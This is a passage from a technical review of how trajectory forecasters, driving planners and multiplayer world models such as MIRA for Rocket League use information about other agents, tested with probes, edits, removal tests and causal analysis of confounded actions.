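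Hard traffic scenes could produce this correlation even if the plan does not depend on the predictions. For example, a car that suddenly cuts in is difficult both to predict and to avoid.

Suppose half of all scenes are easy and half are hard. In easy scenes, a network mispredicts the other car 10% of the time and plans badly 5% of the time. In hard scenes, the figures are 50% and 40%. Within each kind of scene, the two errors are independent. Over all scenes, the network still plans badly 34% of the time when it mispredicts the other car, but only 17.5% of the time when it predicts correctly.

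In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) report an example of scene difficulty raising prediction error. They trained a simple forecaster that receives only the past path of the car it is predicting, with no map and no other road users. In the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, its average error was 6% higher than in the remaining scenes, and its error at the final position was 12% higher. Mispredicting the neighbours could not have caused this, because the forecaster had no information about them.

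Comparing the collisions with similar encounters that ended safely would be useful. If the probability also rose only in the last second of those encounters, late recognition would not explain the collisions.

### Editing the prediction

An intervention avoids the problem of hard scenes, because the researcher compares the same scene with and without the edit. In the early layer, each surrounding vehicle $o$ has its own vector of 128 numbers, $g_o$. To move the vehicle's predicted position to cell $l$, Jeon and colleagues added the probe's weights for that cell, averaged over the set of time horizons $S$ and multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

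$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^s$$

The researchers left the other vehicles' vectors unchanged, ran the remaining layers and used the probe for the network's own car to read its plan from a later layer. In "adaptiveness" cases, they altered a prediction, such as by placing the other car in the path of the network's car, and checked whether the plan adjusted. In "recovery" cases, they replaced a wrong prediction with the right one and checked whether the plan improved.

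| Network | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| RL | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

In one recovery case, the network mispredicted the path of a car driving alongside on the left, and its own decoded plan curved away from the straight road. After the correction, the plan was straight again.

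The edits succeeded in a little over 60% of cases for each network, which is good evidence that information about other vehicles affects the planned path. The evidence that better predictions lead to better plans is weaker, because it comes from the 34 recovery cases, 20 of which succeeded. The RL network's perfect record comes from five scenes and is compatible with a true success rate of about 50%.

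The success rates also need a baseline. Jeon and colleagues show a few examples where they moved the other car to a randomly chosen cell. In some, the plan stayed the same, and in one it became a zigzag. They do not report how often random edits changed the plan, or how often such a change would have counted as a success. A hundred random edits of the same size would provide that baseline.

The edit may also have changed the network's representation of where the car is now. A car's position one second from now is usually close to its current position, so the probe's direction for a future cell probably overlaps with the direction for the current one. The network may therefore have planned around a car that seemed to be in its path already. To test this, a researcher could train another probe on current positions and remove its directions from the edit. If the plan still changed, there would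 be much stronger evidence that the network uses a forecast to plan.

Finally, the researchers measured the effect of their edits with a second probe and did not drive the car with the edited state. Behaviour cloning and the RL network output only the next action, so a decoded position four seconds ahead could change while the steering stayed the same. The grid can also hide real changes. In 15 cases, edits to other cars' predicted positions, such as moving a leading car further ahead, should have made the behaviour-cloning plan speed up. It did so in only 4, but a car that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared gains just 8 metres in four seconds, which may leave it in the same cell. Passing the edited state to the output layer and continuing the simulation would address both problems.

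### Removing a car from the scene

Removing another car from the input is a simpler intervention, because it doesn't depend on a probe finding the right direction. Jeon and colleagues removed random fractions of the surrounding vehicles from 10,000 test scenes. When only the network's own car was left, it drove off the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, although an empty road should be easier. Training on more scenes reduced the problem.

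The networks clearly did not ignore other vehicles. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on them in a spurious way, but a network might also drive badly on an empty road just because such scenes are unusual in its training data.

Earlier removal tests had suggested that forecasting networks make almost no use of neighbouring road users. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied networks that represent a scene as a graph connecting each road user to its neighbours. Cutting a connection stops that neighbour from affecting the forecast. The table gives the average error of the best of several forecasts by one such network, Trajectron++. Units differ between datasets.

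| Data | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| University campus (SDD) | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| City driving (nuScenes) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Professional basketball (SportVU) | 4.86 | 6.62 |

Removing neighbours one at a time can miss their influence. If two pedestrians block a car's path, the car would still stop if one were removed. Makansi and colleagues therefore also calculated Shapley values, which average a neighbour's effect over all combinations of the others. Suppose the forecast is wrong by 5 metres with neither pedestrian and by 1 metre with either or both. Whichever pedestrian is added first reduces the error by 4 metres and the second doesn't change it, so each gets a Shapley value of 2 metres.

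On the street and campus data, even the most useful neighbour had a value close to zero, about the same as a random road user inserted from elsewhere. In basketball, real players mattered much more than random ones. These networks can evidently learn from interactions, but the usual datasets offered little benefit from doing so. That is not necessarily a failure, since most pedestrians and cars keep moving as they were.

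Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested whether forecasting models rely on the road users that matter to the driver. Five people watched each Waymo scene and marked every road user that might influence the driver of the recording car. A road user counted as causal if at least one person marked it, and on average 13% did. The researchers then deleted all the others from the scene. A model that had learned which road users matter should barely have changed its prediction of the recording car's path.

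Deleting irrelevant road users changed the prediction error in each scene by an average of 25 to 38% of its original size, depending on the model. Increases and decreases both count towards this figure, rather than cancelling out. For MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres because 43% of scenes improved, but the average change in either direction was 0.141 metres. The error changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a small share of them. In one scene, the deletion made the model predict right turns in the middle of a straight road.

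| Road users deleted | Average change in error per scene |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| Non-causal, same number as causal | 0.051 m |

The last row controls for the number of road users deleted. Deleting causal road users had nearly three times as much effect as deleting the same number of non-causal ones, so the models did distinguish them to some extent. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models also used irrelevant cars to infer where the road was, overfitted to chance patterns, or struggled with unusually empty scenes.

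The first row is harder to interpret. If a driver braked for a cyclist, a perfect forecaster would stop predicting braking once the cyclist was gone. The test would count this as an error because the forecast would differ from the recorded path.

### Newer forecasters

Recent work suggests that at least some forecasters do take other road users into account. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated both kinds of test on newer models. Removing all neighbours raised the errors of two Waymo forecasters, MTR and EDA, by 28% and 25%. It raised the errors of two other models by 9% and 19% on nuScenes, where Makansi and colleagues had found no effect. Removing only the causal road users changed the errors of MTR and EDA by 62% and 73% per scene, compared with 13% and 17% for the non-causal ones. These models therefore seem to separate relevant from irrelevant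 neighbours better than the 2022 models did.

Jost and colleagues argue that information about many neighbouring vehicles makes forecasts worse. On nuScenes, one model's error was 1.20 metres with all neighbours, 1.32 with none and 1.11 with only the helpful ones. But they identified the helpful neighbours by comparing forecasts with the true path, so the error would appear to fall even if each neighbour's effect were random. For example, if ten neighbours each raised or lowered the error by 5 centimetres at random, keeping only those that lowered it would reduce the error by about 25 centimetres.

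The comparison of training runs doesn't have this weakness. Five copies of the same model, trained from different random starting points, agreed barely more often than chance about which neighbours were helpful. A result from one trained network may therefore be weak evidence about another.

Navarro and colleagues also deleted non-causal road users, but only from their most crowded scenes. Four forecasters had errors 23 to 35% higher in those scenes than in ordinary ones. Some of this increase must come from the scenes, because the forecaster with no information about neighbours also did worse.

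### A removal test for a world model trained by reinforcement learning

Recorded traffic shows only what happened with every road user present, which is why Roelofs and colleagues needed people to judge who mattered. A game can be run again without the other agent. For the DreamerV2 agents in the apple patch, the test could work as follows:

1. Save 1,000 moments from real games, each with the preceding 50 steps of images and actions.
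2. Make a copy of each sequence with the other agent erased from every image.
3. Have the world model process both versions, then generate 15-step rollouts from each with the same fixed actions.
4. Run the real game from the same moments with those actions, once with the other agent and once without it.
5. Compare the predicted difference in remaining apples with the real difference.

The other agent should be erased from the earlier images as well as the last one, because the recurrent memory would otherwise still contain information about it. The saved sequences should also be ones where the other agent ate nothing and fired no shots, so that apples don't vanish without a cause in the edited images.

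Suppose that after 15 steps the real patch has six apples with the other agent present and eight without it. A model that ignores the other agent predicts the same number in both cases. A model that predicts seven and nine is wrong about how fast apples grow, but it correctly predicts that the other agent's presence leaves two fewer apples.

As a control, the other agent could also be removed at moments when it is too far away to reach any apples within 15 steps, which should change nothing. The training data should include some games with only one agent, or the model may fail on the edited images just because it was never trained on an empty patch. Repeating the test on several separately trained models would show whether the result depends on the training run.

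To find out whether the prediction shapes the agent's plan, the researcher could let the policy choose the actions in both versions. If the model predicts that the last apple is safer without the other agent, but the agent is no more likely to leave it uneaten, the policy isn't using that prediction. Even a model that passes all these tests may have learned only that apples disappear faster when another agent is nearby, so the researcher would also need to replace the other agent with one that behaves differently.

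## A Rocket League world model that represents each player's actions

If a world model takes every player's actions as input, a researcher can change one key press by one player and leave everything else as it was, which is a more precise intervention than erasing an agent from a scene. In *MIRA* (2026), Hu, Volhejn and colleagues present such a model for Rocket League, a video game where rocket-powered cars play football. The model has 5 billion parameters and simulates two-against-two matches, showing all four players' views at 20 frames per second on a single graphics processor.

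The training data came from 82,983 matches, about 10,000 hours of play, in which four separate copies of a publicly available bot called Nexto drove the four cars. Nexto had learned by reinforcement learning in self-play. It receives the exact state of the game, while MIRA learned only from video and key presses. Hu and colleagues hope that others will train agents inside such models, but they did not do so themselves.

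### How the key presses enter the model

An encoder compresses each player's video into latent frames, ten per second. The program stacks the four players' latent frames into one grid, and a transformer predicts the next grid by removing noise, as DIAMOND does for Atari. If $z^p_t$ is player $p$'s latent frame at step $t$ and $a^p_t$ is the set of keys that player is pressing, the model learns

$$p_\theta(z^{1:4}_{t+1} \mid z^{1:4}_{\le t},\, a^{1:4}_{\le t})$$

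Nine keys control actions such as steering, jumping and boosting. A small network turns each player's keys into a vector. The model joins the four vectors in the same fixed order as the views and mixes them into a single vector that adjusts the transformer's activations at every position in all four views.

Player 1's key presses feed into the model's prediction of player 3's view as directly as player 3's own do. This is necessary because player 1's car can appear in that view or crash into player 3. But the architecture doesn't specify which car player 1's key presses control, so the model must learn this from the data.

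Other multiplayer models have had trouble matching actions to players. *WanToFight* (2026) describes "ID crosstalk" in a two-player fighting game, where the model mixes up which keys control which fighter when the two cross or overlap. It remedies this by pairing each player's keys with a reference picture of that player's character. *PAWA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each player in a simulated Minecraft world a numerical code, so that a network with shared weights can keep each player's video tied to that player's actions.

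### What actions do and what players choose

MIRA is a centralised model, so it doesn't have to fold the other players' policies into its dynamics. The probability of a whole match, starting from a given state, separates into two kinds of factor:

$$P(\text{match}) = \prod_t \underbrace{\pi_1(a^1_t \mid s_t)\cdots\pi_4(a^4_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{what the players choose}}\;\underbrace{T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^1_t,\dots,a^4_t)}_{\text{what their actions do}}$$

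When the input includes all four players' key presses, training teaches the model only $T$. Suppose a shot is heading for the goal and the defender presses jump. The model has to show the car leaving the ground, but it doesn't have to predict the defender's decision to jump. Hu and colleagues note that the game is nearly deterministic given all four players' actions, so most of the uncertainty about a match lies in the players' choices.

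Someone must supply each player's actions before the model can simulate a match. In their tests of image quality, Hu and colleagues used recorded key presses from real matches, so any skilled defending in those rollouts comes from the recording.

Replaying recorded keys also can't show how players respond to one another. If a researcher changes the attacker's keys so that the shot goes to the other corner, the defender still presses the keys it pressed for the original shot, and an accurate model of $T$ will show it jumping where the ball would have been. That correctly predicts the effect of those keys but not what would happen in a real match, where the defender would have moved to the other corner. Testing a claim about how the defender responds therefore requires a policy for the defender. *ReactiveGWM* (2026) lets either externally supplied actions or a behavioural rule control each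 character in its simulated 2D games.

Hu and colleagues also trained single-player versions of their model, which receive one player's view and keys and have to predict the other three cars. In their rollouts, a car that leaves the view for too long is often gone when the camera turns back, and cars sometimes merge into the ball. The four-player model largely avoids the first failure, and Hu and colleagues never saw the second in its rollouts. However, it receives the other three players' views as well as their keys, so it is unclear how much the actions helped.

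### When a player's keys are missing

MIRA learns something about what players choose because it is trained with action dropout. During training, the program randomly replaces a player's action vector with a marker for "absent", and the model has to predict that player's behaviour from the scene. The largest model uses a dropout probability of 10% for each player, so if the draws are independent, at least one of the four players' actions are missing about $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ of the time. After training, the model can drive any car that no user controls.

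Hu and colleagues write that the model "emulates a theory of mind" for these players. Their evidence is that a car without commands keeps moving and contesting the ball as a real player would. They don't report how closely the car's choices match Nexto's. At most, this evidence supports the habit claim. It can't support the partner-specific claim, because every car in the training data followed the same policy, so the model had no differences between players to learn.

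Because Nexto is public, a researcher could measure how closely the model matches its behaviour. They could start the real game and the model from the same 1,000 moments, withhold one player's actions from the model, and compare where that player's car goes over the next second in each. They could then repeat the test with different actions for an opponent. If the car without actions changes course in the model whenever Nexto does in the real game, the model has learned how Nexto responds, which rollouts with recorded actions cannot show.

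### Do the cars obey their keys?

Hu and colleagues say that their model learns to attribute changes to the correct player and to stay coherent under arbitrary combinations of actions. Their main measure of obedience is the action recoverability ratio (ARR). They train a probe to detect from 0.4 seconds of video which keys a player pressed, then apply it to generated video. For each key $a$,

$$\text{ARR}(a) = \frac{\text{AP}_{\text{generated}}(a)}{\text{AP}_{\text{reconstructed}}(a)}$$

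Average precision (AP) is 1 if the probe ranks every moment when the player pressed the key above every moment when they didn't. The denominator comes from real video that the encoder has compressed and the decoder has restored, so a perfect model should score about 1.

A single-player model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.91 on average. Two models that predicted pixels directly, without the encoder, scored 0.61 and 0.49. The baseline for these scores is above zero, because even a useless detector has an average precision equal to the share of moments when the key is pressed. The bots press the forward key in 82.6% of the short clips, and the probe's average precision for it on real video is 0.965, so a video unrelated to the keys would score about 0.86 (0.826/0.965) for that key. The same calculation gives an average of about 0.44 over all nine keys, so the weaker pixel model's video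 barely follows the commands, while 0.91 is well above the baseline.

A model could also beat 0.44 without obeying anything. The opening frames and the keys come from the same recording, so a model that ignored the keys and predicted Nexto's usual behaviour would often be right. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, show how this can happen. If the training data nearly always pair a situation with the same action, a model can fit the data with

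$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) \approx \sum_{a'} T(s' \mid s, a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, so the model has learned its own player's habits, just as an ordinary Dreamer agent learns its partner's. Nam and colleagues tested models trained on PushT, a block-pushing task in which demonstrators far from the block nearly always move towards it. The models did poorly on a variant where the agent has to avoid the block, even though this required only familiar movements.

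Hu and colleagues checked for this problem with human raters. They took the opening of one clip, applied the actions from another, and asked raters which of two generated videos followed the actions better. The raters' preferences correlated with ARR at 0.84 across models, so ARR seems to reflect both habit and how closely a model follows the actions it is given.

But Hu and colleagues report ARR only for single-player models, which take just one player's key presses as input. They give no score for whether the four-player model moves the right car. Their examples show that the four views agree on what happened. In one, a car destroys an opponent, and the attacker, the victim and a distant teammate each see the same explosion from their own position. The views could all agree even if the model had moved the wrong car.

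Researchers can measure whether a world model attributes each action to the right player. *ActionParty* (2026) measures whether each character in simple 2D games carries out its own command, and finds that some rival models' scores fall close to zero over several steps. For MIRA, a researcher could start four rollouts from the same moment, press jump for a different player in each, and record which cars leave the ground. Repeating this from many starting moments would give a four-by-four table of how often each car jumps, with a row for each player commanded and a column for each car. If the model attributes actions correctly, only the values on the diagonal should be high.

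The evidence on unusual combinations of actions is more informal. Cars that receive no input stay still, although the training matches never showed all four cars at rest. People can also play in the model, even though they press keys more slowly and less regularly than the bots. In about 40 minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. When a player sat still inside the goal, which the bots never do, that player's view sometimes turned to noise before recovering.

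In many of these failures, the model seems to generate the bots' usual behaviour instead of the commanded action. At kickoff the bots nearly always boost towards the ball, and the model reproduces that boost even when the player doesn't command it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the kickoff data. Action dropout might also contribute, since it trains the same network to fill in the bots' usual choices. Training a copy without action dropout and comparing how often the two models produce uncommanded boosts would test this.

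### When two players always act together

Giving a model everyone's actions doesn't guarantee that it learns what each action does. Suppose teammates A and B either both boost or both hold back at each kickoff, with equal probability. Only A's car can reach the ball, which moves at speed 10 if A boosts and stays still otherwise.

A simple model predicts the speed as $w_A a + w_B b$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a boost and 0 otherwise. Any weights that add up to 10 fit the data perfectly. A model with a small penalty on large weights, like the ridge regression used for the Pong probes, sets both to 5.

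| A boosts | B boosts | In the data? | True speed | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 10 | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | 0 | 5 |

More data of the same kind would not help, because the two combinations that reveal the mistake never occur. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, addresses this problem directly. Ghosh treats the agents' hidden intentions as a common cause of their actions and shows that, under certain assumptions, the effect of setting agent $i$'s action is

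$$P(s_{t+1} \mid do(a^i_t), H_t) = \sum_{a^{-i}_t} P(s_{t+1} \mid a^i_t, a^{-i}_t, H_t)\,P(a^{-i}_t \mid H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the observed history, $a^{-i}_t$ is the other agents' actions, and $do$ means that someone outside the game sets the action. The formula weights the others' actions by how likely they are in general, rather than how likely they are when agent $i$ acts this way. In the kickoff example, A boosts half the time, so the expected speed is 5 whether a researcher makes B boost or hold back, and B's boost correctly gets no credit.

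To use the formula, however, one needs to know what happens when only one player boosts. Ghosh therefore adds independent random actions to the demonstrations. With probability $1-\sigma$ an agent follows its expert policy, and with probability $\sigma$ it acts at random:

$$P^\sigma(a^i \mid s) = (1-\sigma)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a^i \mid s) + \sigma\,\zeta(a^i)$$

If $\sigma = 0.1$ and the random action is a coin toss, A and B act differently in $(1 - 0.9^2)/2 = 9.5\%$ of kickoffs. The model that splits the credit is wrong by 5 in each of these, so training would correct it.

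With these data, a model that receives only B's actions would still attribute nearly all of the speed to B, who never affects it. When B boosts, A also boosts about 90% of the time, so the model predicts a speed of about 9 after B boosts and about 1 otherwise. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives a general version of this problem, with two environments that produce identical data because a hidden coin determines the recorded action. In one environment the action causes the outcome, and in the other the coin does. Recording every player's actions has a clear advantage, because a little independent variation is then enough to separate their effects.

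Ghosh tested the method in three small games that require coordination. As $\sigma$ rose, the models' errors on data from an adversarial policy fell in all three, by up to a factor of 100 in a navigation game. Contrary to Ghosh's expectation, an ordinary model did as well as one with an explicit graph of causes and effects when trained on the same data, except in cases such as partial observation. More randomness also takes agents into more kinds of situation, so part of the improvement may come from broader coverage rather than from separating the agents' effects.

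In a game where two agents must take turns in a narrow corridor, random moves can also disrupt the cooperation that the model is supposed to learn from. The benefit of randomness didn't extend to rearranged maps. As $\sigma$ increased, the models' error on those maps rose from about 1.9 to 5.3 times their error on the original map.

In Rocket League, complete confounding is unlikely during most of a match, because the four cars are in different places and face different situations. Kickoffs are the most likely exception. In 16.5% of the matches Hu and colleagues recorded, at least one car received random inputs or none for part of the game. They released these matches but left them out of training. Training on them as well and testing the result with the four-by-four table would show whether confounding matters in practice.

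### A separate part of the latent state for the teammate

MIRA learns what players choose only as a by-product of dropout. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes a Dreamer-style world model with a component dedicated to it. The paper is a proposal and reports no results. It splits the random latent state into an environment part and a teammate part:

$$z_t = [z^{\text{env}}_t,\; z^{\text{team}}_t]$$

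One decoder reconstructs the image from $z^{\text{env}}_t$. Another uses $z^{\text{team}}_t$ to predict a probability for each of the teammate's possible next actions. Both agents' actions then update the memory $h_t$, as in a model that receives everyone's actions, but during imagined rollouts this model can use its own predictions of the teammate's actions. The agent's actor and critic receive $h_t$ and $z^{\text{team}}_t$.

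Leroy-Stone adds a further term to Dreamer's usual training loss. Writing $b$ for the teammate's action, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ToM}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[-\sum_b \pi_t(b)\log\hat{\pi}_t(b)\Big] + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big(q(z^{\text{team}}_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(z^{\text{team}}_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)$$

If $\pi_t$ gives probability 1 to the action that the teammate actually took, the first term is the familiar score for predicting a partner's move, $-\log\hat{\pi}_t(b)$. Computing it requires a record of the teammate's actions, which the DreamerV2 agents in the apple patch did not have. The second term penalises changes in the teammate part that the model could not have predicted a step earlier, to keep that part stable.

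That penalty may slow recognition of a new partner. Going from even odds between two types of partner to certainty adds a penalty of $\alpha \ln 2 \approx 0.69\alpha$ nats. In the earlier Overcooked example, knowing the partner's type saves only about 0.10 nats per decision. With $\alpha = 1$, the total saving outweighs the penalty only if about seven or more such decisions remain.

Leroy-Stone plans to use simple particle simulations to check whether the model separates social from physical dynamics, Overcooked to test coordination with new partners, and Melting Pot to test a wider range of social situations. The planned measures are mostly scores: reward, speed of learning, success with unfamiliar partners, and improvement after a few games with them. As in the apple patch, good scores would not show whether the agent predicts its partner. Reporting the first term of the loss on games with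 unfamiliar partners would test this more directly, with almost no extra work.

The image decoder receives only the environment part, but the image also shows the partner. In Overcooked, $z^{\text{env}}_t$ must therefore encode where the partner is standing, which way it is facing and what it is carrying, or the reconstructed image will be wrong. A probe for the partner's position should succeed on $z^{\text{env}}_t$, even though it is supposed to describe the environment.

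This would be harmless if the environment part held everything visible and the teammate part held only the partner's habits. But the decoder for the partner's actions receives only $z^{\text{team}}_t$. If the partner takes its onion to whichever pot has space, the teammate part must encode that habit, which pot has space, and where the partner is standing. Each part therefore needs information about both the kitchen and the partner, and the loss does not discourage this overlap.

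A researcher could test the teammate part by taking it from a game where the partner circles the kitchen clockwise and inserting it into one where the partner circles anticlockwise. If the predicted moves changed direction, the teammate part would seem to encode the partner's habit. But because the two parts overlap in Leroy-Stone's design, the transplant would also bring facts about the old kitchen, which could change the prediction by themselves. Giving the action decoder both parts as input would remove the need to store the kitchen twice. An additional penalty on the information in $z^{\text{team}}_t$ could then push the model to limit that part to what the current scene doesn't show.
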